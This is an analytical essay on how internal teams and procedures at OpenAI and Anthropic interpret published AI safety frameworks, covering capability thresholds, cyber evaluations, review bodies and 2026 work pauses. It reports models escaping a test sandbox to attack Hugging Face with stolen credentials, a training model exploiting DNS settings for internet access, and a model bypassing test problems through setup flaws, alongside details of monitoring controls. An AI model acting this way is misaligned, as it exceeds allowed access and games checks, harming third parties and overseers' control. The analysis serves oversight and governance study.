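# How internal safety teams and compliance procedures give practical meaning to published AI safety commitments

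## What published safety commitments leave open, and who fills the gap

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or running cyberattacks without a person directing it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the field is still voluntary.

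OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". A footnote defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but there is no comparable threshold for "sufficiently". Before an engineer preparing a model for launch can act on the commitment, somebody has to decide which models it covers, which tests to run, what score counts as dangerous, who judges the safeguards, when the safeguards must be in place, and what exceptions apply.

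### What staff must decide before they can act

The rest of the framework answers some of this. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agentic system (one that carries out long tasks on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees use it. It also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Applying these criteria requires judgment, and OpenAI gives unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders who oversee the framework.

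OpenAI commits to running automated evaluations on every covered model and to setting "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The document does not list these scores. The determination that a model has reached that level rests on both its scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.

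OpenAI's deadline for having safeguards ready depends on how dangerous the model is. The company sorts capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and its safeguards must be ready before deployment. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and its safeguards must be ready during development. OpenAI has since argued for earlier checks in general. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges OpenAI's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after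 release.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must do so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer, and the change must be one that "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The word "meaningfully", like "sufficiently", is open to interpretation.

The largest gap was at the top of the scale, where OpenAI had not yet written a safeguard standard for Critical models in April 2025. The framework called for halting further development until the company specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven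 days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and attached stronger safeguards to the release. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no replacement framework. The working standard for the most dangerous class of model therefore seems to have come from a decision about one model.

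Even the word "halt" needed interpreting, because the framework does not specify whether running a model counts as "further development", so whoever carries out the halt has to decide. Constantin reported that OpenAI had paused work on Astra, but also that new monitoring had applied since 7 August to all Astra inference (running the model, as opposed to training it) using tools, so staff were evidently still running it.

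OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as bringing stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on ailabwatch, finds the new version better organised but objects that the safeguard sections give no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions are accurate. The revision added required reports, a list of what they must contain, and a set of decisions open to the SAG, but no probability, failure rate or other quantity at which the remaining risk is small enough. Staff are to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard at each launch.

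Companies have a serious argument for leaving the text open. In its voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". The first version of the policy, from 2023, included more specific figures, such as a requirement that staff spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic replaced such figures with general requirements in October 2024 because, it said, new research makes specific methods outdated. Anthropic is probably right about the methods, but each time the published text becomes more general, employees decide more of what the promise means, under working rules the public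 does not see.

### Four layers of text

Putting a safety commitment into practice involves four layers. The public commitment is a promise of a sentence or two, addressed to governments, customers and the public. The framework divides that promise into risk categories, capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger further duties) and named roles. Internal procedure consists of operational rules specific enough for staff to follow and for someone else to check. The fourth layer is the individual decision, which applies those rules to one model on one date.

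OpenAI has committed to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from its models. Its framework lists possible safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions), including a second AI system that supervises the model's actions. The framework also suggests time limits for catching harmful actions, without specifying any, and describes the whole list as illustrative. The operational rule came in August 2026. As Constantin described it, automated classifiers sample every token (each fragment of text that a model processes) and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether staff had followed this rule, but nobody could check in the same way whether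 they had sufficiently minimized risk.

A company has to decide whether to switch on monitoring for each model, and OpenAI got one of these decisions wrong. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on that model, and that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Even someone who had read the framework closely, including its tables of safeguards, could not have known that monitoring was off.

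### Voluntary frameworks and compliance frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a voluntary framework, which sets out what the company has chosen to promise, and a separate compliance framework, which explains how it meets particular laws. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains its voluntary policy, while the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) made the same division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

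Voluntary safety frameworks and the compliance documents written for regulators do not cover all the same risks. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under its compliance framework, but the thresholds in its RSP concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025 because the category did not fit its criteria for severe harm, but a year later it included the related risk of "harmful manipulation" in its document for regulators. Terms can also differ in meaning. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the RSP and leaves statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, to its compliance documents. An employee who asks whether a release is "compliant" therefore has to specify which document they mean, because a release can breach one without breaching the other.

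### Who fills the gap

Several groups of people do the work of interpretation, and their titles vary by company.

- Evaluation teams build and run the tests for dangerous capabilities and write up the results.
- Safeguards teams build the defences against misuse, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, and investigate accounts that get past them.
- Legal and compliance staff match company practice to statutes and outside standards. Anthropic's compliance team, for instance, obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.
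- The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the Anthropic employee who carries out the RSP, which includes approving relevant development and deployment decisions and making judgment calls on what the policy means.
- The SAG at OpenAI reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do.
- Executives make the final decision: the chief executive or a designated person at OpenAI, the chief executive together with the RSO at Anthropic.
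- The board of directors oversees the executives. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects some of the company's directors, and over time a majority of them. The board consults it on changes to the RSP, and it approves the choice of external reviewers.

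Anthropic gives one officer the power to interpret its safety policy, approve decisions under it and receive reports that the company has broken it, although staff can also take such reports to someone else. OpenAI has a committee interpret its policy, but leadership appoints the members and can make decisions without the committee.

Even the plainest of the roles can be hard to locate from outside. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. OpenAI denied it, and the outlet conceded that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. Neither side disputes that separate senior staff are responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. OpenAI says that these leads all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin worried that no single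 team now sees all the risks together. Whether that is so depends on what happens at Jain's level, which an organisation chart would not show.

### From pledges to laws

The commitments are recent. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily pledged at the White House to, among other things, test their systems internally and externally before release. Those pledges contained no capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

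The Seoul promise turned a practice of a few companies into an industry expectation, and legislators then began to write it into law. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Meanwhile, companies have kept revising their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, so anyone checking whether the company kept its word first has to find out which version applied at the time.

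### When a procedure changes conduct

The subject raises three questions: how internal procedures turn general wording into rules that people can follow, what determines whether those rules change what a company does, and how much the answer depends on outside legal pressure.

The second question is the hardest, and research on older regulated industries offers two terms for it. Symbolic compliance means having offices and procedures that signal obedience to a rule, whether or not conduct changes. A shop complies symbolically when it puts up a sign about checking the age of customers who buy alcohol and names a manager responsible for the checks. It may also have stopped selling to teenagers, but the sign is not evidence of that. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily work. Suppose a hospital ward requires two nurses to check every dose of a dangerous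 drug, but on most nights one nurse signs for both because the ward is short of staff. The rule is still in force and the forms are complete, but the second check usually doesn't happen.

OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face was a serious lapse, but one lapse does not establish decoupling. Showing that would require monitoring records across many models and many months, which companies do not usually publish. Nor does having an RSO or a SAG show that a company's commitments are merely symbolic, because every procedure that works has a visible office attached to it, as do many that don't work.

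The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that regulated organisations help create the meaning of the law that regulates them, a thesis known as legal endogeneity. If this holds for AI, the procedures companies are writing now will influence what regulators later accept as compliance, even though regulators can demand the records.

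## Turning a risk threshold into a test

Staff first have to turn the general wording of a capability threshold into something they can test. A threshold describes something a model could help people do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. No company can safely find out by letting people try, so its evaluation team tests related skills and infers from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. The team does this in five steps: it describes the harm, breaks it into skills, chooses a test for each skill, sets a pass mark, and decides what an ambiguous result means.

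OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows all five steps. Companies publish a system card with a model to report its test results and safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model that can work on long tasks by itself. OpenAI launched it in February 2026, and it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity.

### From a harm to a list of skills

How a company describes a harm determines what will later count as evidence of it. OpenAI defines a High cyber capability as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A narrower definition, covering one kind of target, would be easier to test but would miss other routes to the same harm. Because OpenAI chose a broad definition,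 its staff have to decide how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is.

The description also needs a baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. If staff instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model crossing the threshold.

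OpenAI broke the cyber threshold into skills by studying past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm by either route. It found that each incident required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities useful in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. If every serious attack needs all three, evaluators can clear any model that lacks one.

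This method assumes that attacks run by AI will need the same skills as attacks run by people. That may not hold, since an attacker with thousands of cheap copies of a model might succeed with less consistency than a human crew needs. The alternative is to organize tests by the stages of the task, as OpenAI does for biological weapons with tests covering five stages from the first idea to release. This covers the whole path, including parts that nobody has yet attempted, but it shows less clearly which part stops attackers.

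### Choosing the tests and the pass marks

OpenAI matched one benchmark to each cyber skill. It used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition-style security puzzles, to test how well the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It tested whole attacks in its own Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks where the model has to plan and complete an operation with many steps.

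| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Capture-the-flag challenges | About equal | About equal | Planning and running a realistic campaign |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | Flaws outside web applications |
| Whole attacks | Cyber Range | 53% | 80% | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

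Outsiders can repeat a measurement on a public benchmark such as CVE-Bench, but its problems may end up in training data. That is less likely with a private benchmark such as Cyber Range, and OpenAI can add scenarios to it as models improve, but outsiders cannot check how hard the scenarios are. Four of the fifteen scenarios were new for this release. GPT-5.3-Codex solved two of the new scenarios and ten of the eleven older ones. GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of the older ones and none of the new ones, so half of the improvement came from the new scenarios.

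The way staff count attempts matters as much as which tasks they choose. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran each problem three times and reported the success rate of a single try, because it wanted to measure consistency. On Cyber Range, it gave the model sixteen tries and counted a scenario as solved if any one of them worked. That method suits attackers who can keep trying, but it can give an unreliable model a high score. A model that succeeds one time in ten would solve a scenario at least once in sixteen independent tries about 81% of the time.

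Refusals can hide what a model can do. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts a refusal on the biology tests as a success.

A pass mark needs a point of comparison, and the obvious one is human performance. For one biology test, OpenAI had twelve PhD scientists answer the questions, then set the mark at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. The choice of test and comparison group can decide the outcome. Every model in the card beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on a set of virology questions, but none reached the median expert's 42% on questions about common laboratory protocols. Expert scores are easy to explain to outsiders,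 but a mark at expert level may be too high if a novice needs much less than expert help to do harm. A lower mark gives earlier warning but also more false alarms.

OpenAI's written discussion of the three cyber tests gives the scores but not the pass marks, though it mentions that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. If CVE-Bench alone decided that, the pass mark was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 problems three times each, so the two models differed by about three of 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The judgment may also have drawn on Cyber Range, where the difference was much larger, but a reader can't tell.

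### Passing every test without settling the question

OpenAI describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High capability. Evaluators can therefore clear a model that fails any of them. A model that passes all three may still fall short of High, because the tests leave out alert defenders, messy networks and most kinds of software. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer use the tests to clear it, although the results did not prove that it was dangerous.

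Someone then has to choose a default. A company can presume that the capability is absent until someone demonstrates it. This spares legitimate users from restrictions, but the first demonstration may be a real attack. The company can also order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as expert testing or an outside study, which should give a better answer but may delay the release. Or it can presume that the capability is present. OpenAI did this because it could not rule the capability out. The rating triggered safeguards against misuse, and a dispute later arose over whether it also required safeguards against misalignment.

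The default mattered because the outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, ran its own challenges and found that GPT-5.3-Codex had success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on vulnerability research and 53% on evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular ran it through different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a separate set of multi-stage scenarios. A company looking for reasons to clear the model could have found them in these results, but they were not enough to rule out the capability.

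A single test can also produce ambiguous results. In two Cyber Range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex bypassed the intended problem by exploiting a flaw in the test setup. OpenAI fixed the flaw and reran the scenarios, and the model solved one as designed and failed the other. Evaluators have good reason to exclude a shortcut, since it wasn't the skill under test, but finding one is also evidence of skill at attacking systems. OpenAI counted the unsolved scenario as a failure and discussed the shortcuts separately, which seems right.

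### A definition that changed between documents

In the same card, OpenAI ruled out a High rating for AI self-improvement and described the threshold as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a longer definition, under which a model is High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

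The paraphrase describes the ability of one model, while the framework's definition describes an effect on the whole company, and a model can meet either one alone. Suppose a model is worse than any mid-career engineer at hard problems, but so fast and cheap that running many copies saves every researcher as much time as an assistant would. It would meet the framework's definition but not the paraphrase. A model that matches an engineer but is too expensive to give to everyone would meet only the paraphrase. The paraphrase also omits the 2024 baseline, which matters more each year because researchers who already work with AI all day will notice less difference from the next model.

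OpenAI's tests fit the paraphrase better than the definition. In one, the model has to reproduce code changes from an internal codebase. In the other, it has to diagnose 20 real problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. Neither measures how much the model speeds up the company's researchers. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on the first test and no better on the second, so the conclusion may be right under either wording. But if staff keep building tests from the card's paraphrase, they will unintentionally enforce a different threshold from the one OpenAI published.

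### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has tried to define its threshold directly by AI's effect on a whole company. The threshold concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic assesses it only for AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold.

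- **Substitution:** the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

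Because gains in AI multiply, Anthropic defines "double" the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of using it, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal ninefold gain, would amount to only about 1.3 normal years.

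Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, while METR estimated that capabilities were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be inflated. Even so, Anthropic would probably have passed a threshold of doubled productivity long ago, while it was still in dispute whether it had passed one of doubled progress.

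### Did the revisions clarify the threshold or move it?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The previous policy also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks before Version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and covered misaligned models under a separate heading.

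In April, Anthropic presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) as a clarification. The February wording could have meant doubled progress in capabilities or doubled productivity, and the company confirmed that it meant progress in capabilities. But the update also introduced the substitution route and replaced the baseline. The old baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024, a fixed historical record that people can at least argue about. The new one was the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, which nobody can observe. Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the changelog, but its web page describes the update as not significantly changing the policy's substance. The changelog is more accurate, although whether the threshold rose or fell depends on how fast one thinks progress would have been without AI.

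In July, version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Greater acceleration must also seem likely, whereas previously it was enough that a continuing trend "could lead" to it. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some index, and progress without AI would by now have slowed to 5. Actual progress of 10 points a year would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require 20.

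Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. It argues that a constant overall pace gives reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is a fair argument about the target, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress in the example above and the company would still be below the threshold.

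The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which METR later thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. The timing was awkward, but it does not establish a motive on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, one of its periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy, and in November the company declared the stricter threshold met. Both facts count against a suspicious reading. Crossing the threshold also requires less of Anthropic than the word might suggest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits at that point to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which is a weaker commitment than a pause.

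### How Anthropic has applied it

In the August report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

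The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the acceleration route concerns the pace of progress across models, so assessing one model answers only part of the question. Staff who record such a decision should note which route they assessed and whether they relied on observation or forecast.

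Anthropic has a good reason for allowing forecasts. Benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and the company has acknowledged that it once recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

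Better measurement might not have settled the matter either. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Under the default that OpenAI used for cybersecurity, a company that could not rule out a doubling would treat the pace requirement as met. Anthropic's threshold, however, applies only once the company determines that it has been reached, so the company can carry on as before while it remains uncertain.

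### Fixed tests or a written argument

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold, because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

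Anthropic's own experience offers some support for the change. In a review of the policy's first year, the company found that its evaluators had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they considered better. The text could be read as requiring a policy amendment first, so its rigid wording made an improvement a possible breach. But the same review found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that those in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic could identify these as shortfalls because it had written down what it was supposed to do. Under a general duty to make a good case, they would be weaknesses in an argument, which people can debate indefinitely.

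Critics object that written arguments give the company more discretion, since it chooses the evidence, weighs it and judges whether its own case is good enough. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low with models up to Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR relied partly on non-public material, whereas anyone can compare a published score with a published pass mark. Still, the review seems to have had some effect, because METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in an updated review.

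Combining fixed tests with fuller arguments is probably more workable than using either alone. The tests can determine when a company owes a fuller argument, and the argument can address what the tests leave out. OpenAI's cyber rating worked roughly this way. The difficult case is when a model crosses a test's threshold and the company wants to argue for releasing it anyway. It then makes sense to require agreement from someone outside the team that wants the release.

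### Signs that a test has stopped working

A pass mark that staff set after seeing the results is a warning sign, because they can easily find reasons for a mark that suits the release. OpenAI's framework requires marks to be set in advance, but readers of the GPT-5.3-Codex card cannot check whether the cyber marks were. An auditor could check if staff made a dated record of the mark, the scoring rule and the list of tasks before the first run. When evaluators add or repair tasks, they should also report results on the old set, so that readers do not mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

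Another is an unvalidated proxy, meaning that nobody has checked whether its scores track the real ability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated networks and none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. The two tests may differ in difficulty or measure different things, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which test better predicts performance in a real attack. OpenAI's deep dives exist partly to answer such questions. Real incidents can also help. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could compare what its model had done with what its earlier tests had predicted.

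Tests also saturate when models score so close to the top that the results no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. OpenAI has stopped reporting the high-school and college levels of its security puzzles as models have improved. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site rud.is. When a test saturates, a company that presumes a capability is present unless its tests exclude it will keep its safeguards on, while one that has to determine that a threshold has been crossed has to rely on trend lines, staff surveys and its own judgment.

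## Deciding whether a model may be released

Once the evaluation team has its results, OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release the model, with advice from a committee. Anthropic's chief executive needs the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so the RSO can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

### What OpenAI's committee can do

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may review a model twice. Staff first send it a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results and anything that affects how to read them. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. Under the Preparedness Framework, this report should identify the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards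 work, the risk that remains, and any notable limits of the information.

The SAG can then recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release. Permanent refusal is not among these options, so the SAG's strongest formal objection is that a model should not be released as proposed. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This approach is sensible for a committee that reviews many launches, since most problems can be fixed without cancelling the release.

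Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chief executive also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs and can therefore settle its advice when members disagree.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which, according to the appendix, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This clause is reasonable, because without it the SAG could hold up a launch by not finishing its work, which would give it a veto that nobody had granted. But OpenAI set no time limit, so the clause applies whether the SAG has stalled for a month or received the report the day before.

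The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can review them and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which is the only formal power in the framework to stop a release that the chief executive wants. Directors can use this power only if they hear of a disagreement in time, and the framework does not require anyone to tell them when leadership rejects the SAG's advice.

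The rules on record-keeping have a similar gap. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions. But it does not promise to record why leadership rejected a recommendation, and its published explanation for a deployment need not mention that anyone advised against it.

OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly closes this gap. It commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The second requirement is especially useful because a later reviewer can check whether any of those conditions have occurred.

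### Two approvals at Anthropic

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the periodic Risk Report and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the RSO must then approve it, and the company informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Individual releases also need the RSO's approval.

On paper, this gives the RSO a power that the SAG lacks. When two people must both approve, either can block the decision, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the SAG. But the RSO is an employee whom the company can pressure or replace, so the power's practical value depends on whether an RSO could refuse an important launch and keep the job.

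The board and the LTBT normally receive the Risk Report without having to approve it, but both must approve when the case rests largely on a comparison with the risk from competitors. Suppose Anthropic argued that a new model would add little danger because two rivals already sold equally capable ones. This might well be true, but each rival could say the same about Anthropic, and standards could then fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them. Commercial pressure also makes this argument tempting, so it makes sense to involve people who gain less from the launch, such as the LTBT's trustees.

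At OpenAI, the SAG may consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a competitor, its framework requires a public acknowledgement but no board vote. OpenAI's rule therefore relies on public criticism after the decision, whereas Anthropic's requires a check beforehand.

Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a capability threshold. It named several councils as examples but did not make clear which would make the final decision on a given model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through both internal and external oversight, among the features that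 developers' policies share. The policies of these three companies have that feature in common but give reviewers very different powers.

### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI had to use its powers to stop work several times in the second half of 2026. The first pauses came after the July attack on Hugging Face, when agents running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the sandbox meant to isolate them. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack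 from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses that followed. Another came in September, after a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's DNS settings (DNS translates website names into addresses) and gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

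| What prompted the pause | What OpenAI stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Running frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, under new controls |
| Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| Hugging Face attack and early results for Astra | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August, under new safety and security requirements |
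| Tests that could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | As each workload met the new controls |
| DNS escape on 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | After 11 days |

These pauses were costly and show that OpenAI was willing to interrupt its research, but most of them followed an incident. The exception is the pause in Astra work that OpenAI announced on 7 August, which followed the company's own evaluations and expert assessments. Of all the pauses, it is the best evidence that OpenAI's own tests can lead the company to stop work before anyone gets hurt.

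OpenAI has also given staff below its top leadership the power to stop a run. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家 reported that the company has since built what it calls a control room, which can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that monitoring now covers all internal uses involving tools.

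The rule on alarms is stronger than anything in the release procedure. Staff are supposed to stop a training run if they can't resolve their doubts about it, whether or not an executive agrees, whereas the chief executive decides what to do if the SAG can't resolve its doubts about a release.

### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

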